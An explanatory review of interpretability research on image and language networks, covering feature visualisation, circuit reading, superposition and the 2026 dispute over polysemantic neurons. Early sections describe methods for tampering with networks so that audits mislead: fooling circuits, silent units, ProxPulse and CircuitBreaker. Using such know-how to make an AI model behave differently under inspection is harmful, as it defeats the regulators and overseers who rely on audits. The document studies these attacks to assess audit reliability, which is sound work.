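None of these experiments can rule out that a picture is unrelated to what the unit does on photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) built networks in which the two are unrelated. They call a visualisation method unreliable if someone can change a unit's picture without changing the unit's behaviour on relevant test data.

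Their "fooling circuit" has six units. Suppose unit F responds to feathers and unit D to doughnuts. The aim is to build a unit A that responds to feathers in photographs but has the feature visualisation of a doughnut detector. A small added classifier, E, outputs 1 if the network's input is a photograph and 0 if it is a generated picture. Two further units, B and C, use this output to block one of the signals:

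B = ReLU(D − kE)

C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

Here k is a large constant, say 100. For a photograph with F = 8 and D = 3, E is 1, so B = ReLU(3 − 100) = 0 and C = ReLU(8 − 0) = 8. Unit A outputs 8, the same as the feather detector. For a generated picture with the same values of F and D, E is 0, so B = 3, C = 0, and A outputs 3, the same as the doughnut detector. Gradient ascent on A therefore follows the gradient of D and draws a doughnut.

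Geirhos and colleagues built a circuit that gives a unit a misleading visualisation while largely preserving its response to photographs. The circuit includes a classifier that distinguishes photographs from the images produced during feature visualisation. This is easy because feature visualisation starts from noise and never passes through anything that resembles a photograph, and the classifier was 99.49% accurate on images it had not trained on. When they added a copy of the circuit to every unit in the last layer of InceptionV1, so that each unit's visualisation showed another unit's picture, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 69.1% to 68.7%. They also replaced the part of the circuit that supplies the misleading picture with a filter containing a fixed image, and made units whose visualisation was the Mona Lisa.

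A second method, which needs no classifier, exploits the fact that generated pictures usually activate units far more strongly than any photograph does. Geirhos and colleagues added units to a layer of ResNet-50, with biases so low that these units output zero for photographs. During feature visualisation, these "silent units" switched on and determined the picture. All 512 units in the layer ended up with nearly identical pictures, and the network's accuracy did not change.

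Both methods require someone to alter the network and know how the inspector will make the pictures. A company might do this to hide something from a regulator, though Geirhos and colleagues do not know whether that is a realistic threat. They conclude that someone who did not train a model cannot rely on feature visualisation to audit it. For a network that nobody has tampered with, these results show only that a network can in principle process photographs and generated pictures separately. Experiments are needed to find out whether ordinary training leads to anything similar.

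### How an ordinary network processes the pictures

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether an unaltered InceptionV1 processes generated pictures the way it processes photographs. They generated pictures for units in the last layer, where each unit's category is known, and recorded how these pictures activated the earlier layers. If the network uses the same detectors for a generated "cat" as for a photograph of a cat, the two should produce similar activations.

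The researchers measured similarity with a rank correlation, which is high when two images activate the same units most strongly. They then rescaled it for each layer so that 1 is the average similarity between two photographs of the same category and 0 is the average for two photographs of different categories. Suppose that in one layer the correlation is 0.5 for two cats, 0.2 for a cat and an aeroplane, and 0.23 for a photograph of a cat and the generated cat. The rescaled value is (0.23 − 0.2) / (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.1, so in that layer the generated cat is only slightly more similar to a real cat than an aeroplane is.

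The values were close to zero through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Two other similarity measures gave the same result. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the pictures take a different path through the network and so do not explain how it processes photographs.

This is the most important result for ordinary networks, but the conclusion goes somewhat further than the measurement. The check compares whole patterns of activation and does not trace which units caused the final response. A generated cat might have the right eyes and ears, repeated many times on a strange background, and still produce a very different overall pattern. Geirhos and colleagues accept that low-level features may differ, but they expect a good picture to produce activations like those of photographs in the middle layers, which are supposed to detect complex patterns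 and parts of objects. They found little similarity even there. At the very least, anyone who uses a picture to explain the intermediate steps needs further evidence.

The check covered only last-layer units and the 2017 method. VITAL would probably do better, but partly because it optimises for something close to what the check measures. Geirhos and colleagues add that passing the check would not prove a method trustworthy.

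### What the impossibility theorems prove

Geirhos and colleagues prove that no method can be guaranteed to solve these problems if it provides only a unit's most and least activating images.

The main theorem treats a unit as a function f from images, with pixel values between 0 and 1, to activations between 0 and 1. A perfect feature visualisation gives the user the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with those two activations. The user may apply any rule to this information to predict f(x) for a new image x. Always guessing the midpoint between the two activations gives an error of at most half the range between them. The theorem is that no rule can guarantee a smaller error. For any rule and any unit, there is another unit with the same two images and activations for which the rule's prediction on some image is wrong by at least half the range.

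A two-pixel example shows how the extremes can leave a unit's behaviour open:

f(x) = 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂

g(x) = 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂

Two units, f and g, each take a two-pixel image as input. Both have their lowest activation, 0, at the image (0, 0) and their highest, 1, at (1, 1), so their feature visualisations are identical. But the image (1, 0) gives an activation of 0.9 for f and 0.1 for g, so the visualisations cannot show which pixel matters more to each unit.

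The theorem holds for neural networks in general, for networks trained in the usual way, and even when the user knows that the activation never falls as a pixel's value rises. A related theorem shows that the user cannot be sure whether a new image's activation will be closer to the maximum or to the minimum. However, the user can predict the activation if the unit is constant or is a straight-line function of a single number. If the user knows that the activation changes slowly enough as the image changes, they can at least tell which extreme a new image's activation is closer to.

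These worst-case results rule out a guarantee for every possible unit and image. They do not show how often pictures mislead people about the units that training produces, so they are consistent with the 82% that Borowski and colleagues measured. The theorems also assume that the user has only the extremes and general knowledge about the type of function, whereas an investigator can usually look at the weights, collect photographs that activate the unit moderately, and run experiments. For an altered network, the theorems imply that perfect optimisation alone would not guarantee that a deception is detected.

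### Attacks on dataset examples and circuits

An inspector could expose the fooling circuit by looking at dataset examples, because the supposed doughnut detector would respond most strongly to photographs of feathers. In *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024) developed ProxPulse, an attack that changes both the synthesised pictures and the top dataset examples. It retrains the network's existing weights without adding units. One part of the training objective keeps the network's answers close to the original ones. The other raises the activations for a few chosen photographs and images very similar to them, so that gradient ascent and a search through the dataset both lead to those images.

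On AlexNet, an older convolutional network, most channels in the attacked layer ended up with the same top photographs and nearly the same generated picture. The network's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, but the channels could still have changed what they did. In the fifth convolutional layer, the ranking of photographs by how strongly they activated a channel stayed much the same (an average rank correlation of 0.75), so the new pictures were misleading about most of what the channel did. In the fourth layer the correlation was −0.28, so those channels had probably changed their behaviour, and the new pictures may have been partly accurate.

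Nanfack and colleagues then examined circuits, using an automatic method that chooses a channel and scores each connection leading to it. The score is the connection's weight multiplied by the gradient of the channel's activation with respect to that weight. The highest-scoring connections form the circuit, and a generated picture illustrates each channel in it. ProxPulse changed these circuits surprisingly little. In the main example, at least half of the channels shown in each earlier layer remained. When the researchers kept only 30% of the connections, the false picture of the chosen channel disappeared and something like the original came back. An inspector who checked the circuit would have had a good chance of noticing the attack.

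The researchers therefore designed a second attack, CircuitBreaker, aimed at the circuit itself. It preserves the picture of the chosen channel while lowering the scores of the connections that originally ranked highest. Afterwards the automatic method found a circuit made up largely of different channels, and the ranking of connections in earlier layers bore little resemblance to the original. Accuracy stayed about the same. Both circuits looked plausible to the researchers, and the new one reproduced the channel's activations about as well as the old one had.

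CircuitBreaker targeted one circuit at a time, and Nanfack and colleagues report less success in attacking several at once while preserving accuracy. Disguising a whole network would presumably be harder. Retraining also changed the weights, so the new circuit may correctly describe a network that now works differently. For ordinary networks, the result shows that neither good accuracy nor a plausible diagram establishes that a circuit is the only reasonable account of a channel, but it does not show that ordinary training produces deceptive circuits.

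### Pictures as a source of hypotheses

Researchers who use feature visualisation can accept most of this evidence and still defend the method. A picture may suggest an explanation that nobody would otherwise have thought of, even if it cannot confirm that explanation. Geirhos and colleagues call feature visualisations a useful tool for analysing what networks represent, but recommend using them to explore rather than to confirm, and always alongside other methods such as dataset examples.

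If a picture suggests that a unit detects dogs' heads, for example, an investigator can collect new photographs with and without dogs, predict the activations and compare them with the real ones. Covering the heads should lower the activation much more than covering an equal area elsewhere. Some of the photographs should activate the unit only moderately, because people in the 2023 experiment learned little about such images from the extremes. If the picture leads to a wrong prediction, the investigator has lost some time but has not drawn a false conclusion.

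This defence works well for ordinary networks. The choice of tests matters more for a network that someone may have altered, because ProxPulse can change the top photographs as well as the generated pictures. Tests on a broad range of ordinary photographs should be harder to defeat, since an attacker who wants the network to keep working must preserve much of its behaviour on them. In AlexNet's fifth layer, the top few photographs changed completely, but photographs from across the whole range would still have shown much of what the channels originally did.

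## Circuits read from the weights of an image network

Pictures and photographs can suggest what a unit detects, and the weights show how the network computes it. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, compare reading the weights to reverse-engineering a compiled program, where an engineer has to work out what each stored value stands for before the instructions make sense. They use feature visualisations as names for the units, since a picture of a dog's head is easier to work with than the label 4b:409, but if the name is wrong, the reading of the weight will be wrong too.

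### From a list of weights to an algorithm

A grid of weights connects each pair of channels in neighbouring convolutional layers, with one weight for each relative position, or 25 in a 5×5 convolution. A positive weight in the top row means that activity in the earlier channel above the later unit's centre excites that unit.

To read a circuit, a researcher picks a unit and lists the earlier channels with the largest positive and negative weights to it. The researcher then looks at where in the grid those weights fall and states the rule they imply.

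Suppose a car detector has only two positions, above and below, and takes its input from a window detector and a wheel detector, which output 1 if their part is present and 0 if it isn't. The weights are +2 for windows above, +2 for wheels below and −1 for each part in the wrong place, and the bias is −3:

activation = ReLU(2 × windows above + 2 × wheels below − windows below − wheels above − 3)

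| Image | Total before ReLU | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Upright car | 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 | 1 |
| Upside-down car | −1 − 1 − 3 = −5 | 0 |
| Windows above, no wheels | 2 − 3 = −1 | 0 |
| Both parts in both places | 2 + 2 − 1 − 1 − 3 = −1 | 0 |

The weights therefore implement the rule "windows above and wheels below, and neither in the wrong place". Adding up each channel's weights across positions would give +1 for windows and +1 for wheels, which would hide the fact that the unit distinguishes upright cars from upside-down ones. We can also predict from the weights that changing the bias from −3 to −1 would let either windows above or wheels below activate the unit alone (2 − 1 = 1).

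InceptionV1 has a unit much like this in module 4c. Olah and colleagues found that wheels excite it at the bottom of its grid and windows at the top. Voss and colleagues show the same layout by generating a picture for each grid position, using the weighted combination of earlier channels at that position as the target. This works less well if one position responds to several very different things, because a single picture cannot show them all.

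Real units have far more inputs than the toy detector. Module 3a outputs 256 channels, so a unit in module 3b with a 5×5 grid for each of them has 6,400 weights. Researchers usually examine the largest weights and leave out the many small ones. Voss and colleagues do not know how much of the computation depends on the small ones. If 20 weights were 0.5 and the other 6,380 were 0.01, the large ones would add up to 10 and the small ones to about 64. The small weights would matter this much only if most of their inputs were active together, but a diagram of the 20 largest would not show whether they were.

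Many of InceptionV1's larger filters also come after a bottleneck, a step that first squeezes the channels into a much smaller number. Researchers multiply the weights on either side of the bottleneck to get a single grid for each pair of channels, which ignores the ReLU in between. They sometimes do the same across whole layers, and this can hide a connection completely. Suppose a boundary detector responds when fine texture appears on one side of a line but not the other. If *l* and *r* are the amounts of fine texture on the left and right, it could compute:

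ReLU(*l* − *r*) + ReLU(*r* − *l*)

The output is 1 when only one side has texture. Without the ReLUs, the sum is (*l* − *r*) + (*r* − *l*) = 0, so multiplying the weights makes texture appear to have no effect on the detector. Voss and colleagues found this kind of cancellation in a real boundary detector in module 3b.

### The evidence on curve detectors

In the most thorough study of this kind, Olah and colleagues collected several types of evidence about ten units in module 3b that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. They considered these curve detectors a good test case because they fall between edge detectors, which most researchers accept, and detectors for things like ears and faces, which many doubted.

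Feature visualisation produced curves every time, even with a diversity term. The experiments in the last section showed that this is little evidence of how a unit responds to ordinary photographs, so the team also looked at the whole range of activations. One researcher sorted more than 800 images by hand, drawn in equal numbers from each band of activation, without seeing how strongly they activated unit 379. The strongest activations came from curves at the unit's preferred orientation, and weaker ones from curves too flat or slightly tilted. The most negative values before the ReLU came from curves turned more than 45 degrees away from that orientation.

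Unit 379 is active in only about 11% of cases, and usually weakly. When the team weighted images by how much they contributed to the unit's average activation, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total. The remaining 45% is a lot for a supposedly pure curve detector. The team attributes it to labelling errors and noise, and found faint curves in many of the images when it used feature visualisation to picture the earlier units that had excited unit 379. This explanation is plausible, but the pictures are not fully independent evidence because they rely on feature visualisation.

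Many of the photographs that most strongly activated unit 379 showed clocks, so the unit might have been detecting clocks rather than curves. The team therefore drew its own curves and varied their orientation and curvature. Some of these drawings raised a unit's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs. Straight lines and sharp corners had much less effect, and activation rose as the corners became rounder. Colour made little difference. However, barely visible changes to a drawing could change the activation by several standard deviations, so the units are less reliable than the name "curve detector" suggests.

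Rotating photographs that activated one curve detector made it gradually stop responding, while the detector for the next orientation started to respond. The ten curve detectors left some gaps between orientations, which units that respond to two orientations help fill. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find additional curve detectors that also help fill these gaps.

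The curve detectors in 3b take their main input from simpler curve and line detectors in 3a. The large positive weights between an early curve detector and a later one with the same orientation form a curve across the 5×5 grid. The later unit therefore adds up evidence for a short piece of curve at each point along the arc. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same arc. If the arc crossed five cells, with a weight of +1 for a matching piece in each and −1 for an opposing one, a complete curve would score 5, a curve with two pieces missing would score 3, and an opposing curve would score −5. The ReLU would turn the −5 into 0. Responses to the photographs followed the same order, with imperfect curves between perfect and opposing ones.

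Units in later layers use the curve detectors in ways that fit this account, for example to detect circles and spirals. Olah and colleagues conclude that anything else that activates the curve detectors must be rare or have a weaker effect, but they do not claim to have ruled it out. They also do not understand what many of the smaller weights do.

### Writing the weights by hand

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, tested their understanding of InceptionV1's curve detectors by building their own. One team member chose the weights without looking at InceptionV1's, relying on the team's account of the algorithm. Olah, in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a set of slides from a 2020 talk, describes a small Python program that filled in the reconstruction's roughly 50,000 weights, for hundreds of neurons over five layers. The reconstruction combined edge detectors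 into detectors for short lines, then for longer lines and early curves, and finally for full curves. At each step, positive weights ran along the shape that the next unit was meant to detect.

The researchers then tested the hand-written and trained detectors on the same drawn curves. The hand-written detectors responded approximately as the trained ones did across a range of radii and orientations.

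Writing working curve detectors by hand is much harder than drawing a plausible diagram, because a vague or badly mistaken account of the algorithm would not have produced them. Their success shows that the algorithm is sufficient to detect curves in drawings. But the hand-written detectors could not handle varied colours and textures, which are common in photographs, as well as the trained units can. The comparison on drawings also could not show whether the trained units have a second function in photographs, or how well InceptionV1 would classify photographs if the hand-written detectors replaced its own.

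Two networks can produce similar outputs using different algorithms, as the two small networks in the first section showed. The evidence that InceptionV1 works this way comes from its own weights, and the reconstruction supports this interpretation of them.

### Rotated copies and mirrored pathways

The reconstruction would have been far more laborious if every curve detector had worked differently. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, show that many units in InceptionV1 are transformed copies of one another. Some differ by a rotation, and others by colour, size or a left-right flip. Nobody built these copies into the network, unlike the copies of a filter at different positions. The weights between families of copies follow the same symmetry:

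W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b))

Here W(a → b) is the weight from unit a to unit b, and T replaces each unit with its transformed copy, for example the one rotated by 36 degrees. In a convolution, the grid of weights rotates as well. Ten early curve detectors and ten later ones form 100 pairs, but if only the angle between the two matters, a researcher needs to understand just ten patterns. In practice the copies are inexact, so a researcher who studies only one may miss exceptions. Finding the families of copies also takes considerable work.

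Circuit analysis can also explain units that nobody expected. Fifteen units in module 3a respond to fine texture on one side and a smooth area on the other. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) reports that they often respond to the edge of an in-focus object against a blurred background. Most of their inputs fall into two groups, one for fine texture and one for smooth areas. Each detector has positive weights for one group where it has negative weights for the other, and the detectors differ only in the direction of this arrangement. Tests with artificial patterns confirmed that the two groups respond to how fine a texture is, largely regardless of its orientation. Of the 20 units in module 3b with the strongest connections to these detectors, eight help to detect boundaries.

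InceptionV1 detects dogs' heads with a longer circuit that spans four layers. Olah and colleagues found that it has two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, rather than responding to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. The pathways inhibit each other, and a later unit responds to either direction. In a simplified version, with L and R as the evidence for each direction, that unit computes ReLU(L − R) + ReLU(R − L). If L is 5 and R is 1, the result is 4, and swapping the two values leaves it unchanged. If both are 5, the result is 0. In the real circuit, parts of the head also influence the later units by routes that bypass the two pathways.

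The positions of the weights fit this account. The units that detect a head with a neck are excited by a head only when the head is on the appropriate side. In the step that merges the two directions, the areas of positive weight extend from the centre in different directions for left- and right-facing heads, so the snouts end up in the same place.

Olah also tested the right-facing pathway by removing its head-and-neck detector, and the network then misclassified animals that faced right. This is stronger evidence than the diagram because the circuit predicts which animals the edit should affect. The test supports the role of only that one unit, so the rest of the four-layer account still depends on reading the weights.

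### Whether the same circuits appear in other networks

Olah and colleagues also found curve detectors in other networks, including AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, so the detectors are probably not specific to InceptionV1. But a different circuit may produce a similar unit in another network. Olah and colleagues therefore set a higher standard of finding matching features over several layers of different networks and showing that the same pattern of weights connects them.

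The high-low frequency detectors come closest to meeting it. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* found them in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, always between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. The paper also examined the weights of AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50, using a method that summarises many weights as a combination of a few shared patterns. In all three, the two strongest patterns were fine texture and smooth areas, arranged on opposite sides as in InceptionV1.

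The method will extract two patterns from almost any set of weights, but it does not require one to be fine texture and the other smooth areas. Similar patterns also appeared in networks without InceptionV1's bottleneck, which could have made its own two patterns look unusually clean. This is good evidence that the circuit recurs, at least for one step between two layers in a few convolutional networks trained on photographs. However, the researchers were looking for a detector they already knew, and they did not count how many of InceptionV1's other circuits have no counterpart in other networks.

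Olah, Cammarata and colleagues also tested a prediction by training a network loosely modelled on InceptionV1 in which half of the units had to come in 16 rotated copies. If they had identified InceptionV1's families correctly, similar families should appear in the new network. In its version of module 3b, they found counterparts to the curve detectors, boundary detectors and detectors for parting fur. They identified these counterparts by inspection, and the network classified images very badly because they had made no effort to tune it. Both networks were trained on ImageNet, so the result provides little evidence about networks trained on other kinds of data.

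Olah mentions some networks trained to play Atari games as a possible exception, because they seemed to learn few meaningful features of any kind. There is no comparable evidence that the dog-head circuit recurs across networks. ImageNet has more than a hundred categories of dog, and a network trained on fewer dogs would benefit less from such a circuit.

### How much of InceptionV1 the project explained

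In his 2020 talk, Olah said that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well", including about 80% of those in early vision. Early vision means the first five layers, up to module 3b, which contain 1,056 neurons, so 80% would be around 850. The total of roughly 10,000 includes more than the nine modules' 5,488 output channels.

These figures are the team's own judgement, and the standard varied widely, from months of study for some units to a few minutes for others. The team also had low confidence in some of the families it sorted them into. The figures count neurons whose role the team could describe, so they do not mean that it could explain 30% of the network's decisions. That would also require explaining the weights between the neurons, including the small ones. Olah said in the same talk that nobody completely understood any non-trivial neural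 network.

Studying the curve detectors took months, although the team had expected it to take a week. If every ten units took one month, one person would need about 46 years to study the 5,488 output channels. A rough description would take less time, because the team says it grasped the basics of the curve detectors at first glance, and the months of work also produced methods that others could reuse. But a detailed account of a whole network would require studying most of its units about as closely as the curve detectors, and few others have been studied that closely.

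Some units also remain hard to interpret this way, however much time a researcher spends on them. The car detector in module 4c has a readable circuit, but in the next module the network spreads the car signal over several units that mainly detect dogs, and a unit in 4e responds to both cats and cars. Because these units respond to more than one kind of object, a weight from any of them has no single meaning.

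Researchers who want to read the weights of language models face the same difficulty. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* still treats the weights as the natural basis for an account that holds across all inputs, but identifies neurons with several meanings as a main obstacle. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) discuss connections that exist only because features share neurons and that play no useful part in the computation. They write that they turned to attribution graphs, which explain a model's behaviour on one example at a time, mainly to avoid these connections.

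## Neurons that respond to several things, and the dispute over why

The best-known polysemantic neuron is unit 55 in module 4e of InceptionV1, usually written 4e:55. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues reported that it responded to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars.

Such a neuron makes a circuit harder to interpret. Suppose a later unit has a weight of +2 from 4e:55, which might pass on evidence of cats, cars or both. If the later unit detects taxis, it has to cancel the response to cats, perhaps with a weight of −2 from a fur detector. A cat's face that activates 4e:55 and the fur detector at 3 each then gives 2 × 3 − 2 × 3 = 0, while a car that activates only 4e:55 at 3 gives 6. A researcher can't interpret the first weight without finding the second, and the fur detector may have other meanings too. If each neuron has three meanings, a connection between two neurons has nine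 possible readings, and a chain of four neurons has 81.

### Storing three features in two neurons

Many researchers explain polysemantic neurons by superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features' directions overlap. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied superposition in tiny networks trained to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then reconstruct the list.

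Three features fit into two neurons if their directions are 120° apart:

f₁ = (1, 0)

f₂ = (−½, √3/2)

f₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

The network stores an input by adding up the directions of the features present. To read a feature back, it multiplies the stored vector by that feature's direction, entry by entry, sums the results and applies a ReLU. Before the ReLU, the sum is 1 when a direction is multiplied by itself and −½ when it is multiplied by either of the other two.

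| Features present | Stored vector | Readings before ReLU | Readings after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (½, √3/2) | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature that appears alone reads back perfectly, because the ReLU clears the negative readings of the other two. Two features together weaken each other to 0.5, and all three cancel out. The first neuron has a nonzero value for each of the three features, so anyone who studied it alone would call it polysemantic. (The neurons in this example can take negative values.)

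Superposition is worthwhile only if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Let each feature be present with probability p, independently of the others, and measure the error by adding up the squared differences between the true values and the readings. Two features together cost 2 × 0.5² = 0.5, and three cost 3, so the expected error is:

3p²(1 − p) × 0.5 + p³ × 3 = 1.5p² + 1.5p³

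The network could instead give one neuron to each of two features and ignore the third, which would then always read as 0. The expected error would be p. If p is 0.01, superposition's expected error is about 0.00015, which is 66 times smaller. If p is 0.5, superposition's expected error is 0.56, so ignoring the third feature is better.

Two neurons can hold more than three features, but with more confusion. Five evenly spaced directions are 72° apart, so a single active feature also produces a reading of about 0.31 for each of its neighbours. A negative bias can remove these false readings, but it also weakens the correct one. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives an example with five concepts in two neurons, where activating "dog" and "heart" together might register as "apple". Real layers have thousands of neurons, which leaves room for very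 many directions that barely overlap.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

The toy networks show that training can produce superposition when features are sparse. This result doesn't explain why 4e:55 responds to both cats and cars, because a neuron can look polysemantic for other reasons.

For one thing, the features may simply not line up with the neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and only two features, f and g:

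A = 0.7f + 0.7g

B = 0.7f − 0.7g

Both neurons respond to both features, but the two directions, (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7), are at right angles. The next layer can recover f from A + B and g from A − B without interference. There are as many neurons as features, so this isn't superposition.

The things that activate a neuron may also share a property that nobody has noticed, or the network may have learned badly. Sparse autoencoders, which the next section explains, don't show which explanation is right. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* reports that they can split some of InceptionV1's polysemantic neurons into features with clearer meanings. We would expect this if the network had packed unrelated features together, but a single broad detector for pointed shapes could also split into one feature for pointed shapes on cats and another for pointed shapes on cars.

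### Scoring a label for every neuron in GPT-2 XL

Language models seemed to have the same problem on a much larger scale. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, tried to label all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, using the newer GPT-4. The procedure had three steps:

1. GPT-4 read passages that strongly activated a neuron, with the neuron's activation on each token, and wrote a short label.
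2. GPT-4 then saw only the label and some other passages, and estimated the neuron's activation on each token.
3. A program computed the correlation between the estimated and real activations. This was the label's score. A perfect match scores 1, and estimates unrelated to the real activations score about 0.

Most labels scored poorly. Only about 1.7% of the neurons had a score above 0.7, the level at which a label accounts for roughly half of the variation in activation. This figure was inflated, because the test passages included some chosen because they strongly activated the neuron.

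A neuron with two meanings tends to get a low score. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on four out of ten tokens, two about cats and two about cars, and 0 on the rest. If the label is "cats", GPT-4 would predict 10 for the two cat tokens and 0 for the others. The correlation is 0.61, below the 0.7 threshold, even though the label correctly describes half of the tokens that activate the neuron.

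But a low score doesn't prove that a neuron has several meanings. GPT-4 might have written a bad label for a simple neuron, or misjudged how strongly the neuron would respond to text that fitted a good label. Results from newer labelling methods suggest that the procedure caused some of the low scores. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) assume that most neurons have several meanings. They use a group of AI agents to sort the things that activate a neuron into clusters, describe each cluster, and revise the descriptions after checking them against the neuron's activations. These explanations match the activations significantly better than those written in a single pass. The improvement doesn't show whether the clusters within a neuron are related.

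### The argument that networks are "already clean"

On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata, one of the people most responsible for the idea of superposition in InceptionV1, withdrew it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that researchers, including himself, misread the standard evidence, though he presents the essay as a working hypothesis. He had worked on *Zoom In* and *Curve Circuits* and started the GPT-2 XL labelling project, and he now works at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability.

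It reinterprets 4e:55 as a detector for V shapes. Cat faces and the fronts of cars seen at an angle both taper to a point. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it doesn't respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Cammarata says that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons of this general kind, each of which detects a pose that cars, dogs and other objects share.

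The dobermann is a useful case because the V-shape account gives a reason why it doesn't activate the neuron. The pool table and the train are harder to explain if the neuron merely combines cats and cars. However, Cammarata added on 30 October that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common. If a cat's face activates the neuron much more than an equally pointed flame does, "V shape" describes only part of what the neuron detects.

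The essay also reconsiders the circuit that *Zoom In* used to introduce superposition, in which the network seems to spread the car signal over dog neurons. Cammarata and Olah found it in 2019 and thought the network was storing the car signal there for later neurons to read out. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he has never seen another circuit of this kind and knows of no other published example. If he is right, the original argument for superposition in InceptionV1 no longer has its main example, though other networks may still use superposition.

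He calls his alternative recursive generalisation. During training, a neuron that responds to one thing starts responding to something similar, and then to something similar to that. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then extended to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would think the neuron had two unrelated meanings. In superposition, a network combines unrelated features in one neuron because they rarely occur together and so rarely interfere, whereas in recursive generalisation it combines things because each is similar to its nearest neighbour in the chain.

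Cammarata tested this by training new versions of InceptionV1. In the original network, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. He changed the architecture to help deep layers learn, kept the training data and model size the same, and judged 99–100% of the last-layer neurons in the new version easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly legible throughout. In small networks, a single neuron might cover many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars.

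This is the essay's best evidence, because if a shortage of neurons caused superposition, as is supposed, the smallest networks should have contained the most unrelated mixtures. But Cammarata himself judged what was "legible", and he was testing his own hypothesis, which weakens the evidence.

### What the new percentages count

The figures for language models drew the most attention. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata, using modern AI tools, found one main meaning for about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 XL. In Qwen3-32B, a much newer open model, he estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

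A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, as inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, explains. The ReLU neurons described earlier can't be negative, but neurons in many newer language models multiply two numbers, a gate g and a second value u:

activation = SiLU(g) × u

SiLU is a smooth variant of ReLU. If g is 4, SiLU(g) is about 3.9, so the activation is 7.9 when u is 2 and −7.9 when u is −2. The neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector w to the residual stream, so it adds 7.9w in the first case and subtracts 7.9w in the second. Positive and negative activations can occur in quite different texts. A neuron that has one role when positive and an unrelated role when negative therefore counts as two clean poles.

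The 1.7% and 90% figures don't show how the share of interpretable neurons changed over three years, because they measure different things. As the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *I Can See Everything*, they come from different models, and one counts neurons while the other counts poles. Even for GPT-2 XL, the 2023 study tested whether a label could predict activations token by token, while the new audit tests whether a neuron has one main meaning. Sampling error is a smaller problem. With 500 neurons, it is only about four percentage points either way for the 70% figure.

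Cammarata calls the Qwen audit preliminary and says the result depends on how many of the weak activations he counts and what he regards as one thing. For example, the weak activations of a neuron for the *Titanic* include other voyages and steam engines. The tools can also make a neuron look less coherent than it is. Some of the *Titanic* neuron's "unrelated" activations came just before the word "boat", which the tool missed because it used only the preceding text. When he examined smaller sets more closely and considered only strong activations, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. This is a weaker requirement than having one meaning, since a neuron with two related meanings also meets it.

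### Whether "one main job" is too loose

IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, finds the work interesting but thinks the essay's standard for a single meaning is too loose. Several of its examples still look polysemantic to him, and he called the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

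However, people can find a connection between almost any two things if they look long enough. Some of Cammarata's connections are easy to check. One neuron responded to "pr", to encoded web addresses and to some Bengali text. The addresses contained "pr" words when decoded, and the Bengali had the same connection in translation, though Cammarata had at first thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture. The link between "iy" and "do it yourself" is looser. It explains how the neuron might have developed, but someone who knew only that the neuron detects "iy" would not predict that it also responds to the full phrase.

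Cammarata thinks it matters little whether we count such a neuron as having one meaning or three, and that the important question is why the meanings share a neuron. This is reasonable as a claim about how networks learn, but a neuron with three related meanings can still leave a weight ambiguous to someone reading a circuit.

The essay promised a companion paper, which Goodfire published on 10 November 2026. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-wrote, partly answers the objection by relying less on whether the texts seem related. The researchers trace which earlier neurons drive a neuron each time it activates and which later ones use its output, then group these occasions into "modes" in which the neuron does the same work. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, most neurons had either a single mode or one mode far more important than the rest. The researchers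 acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, such as a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes.

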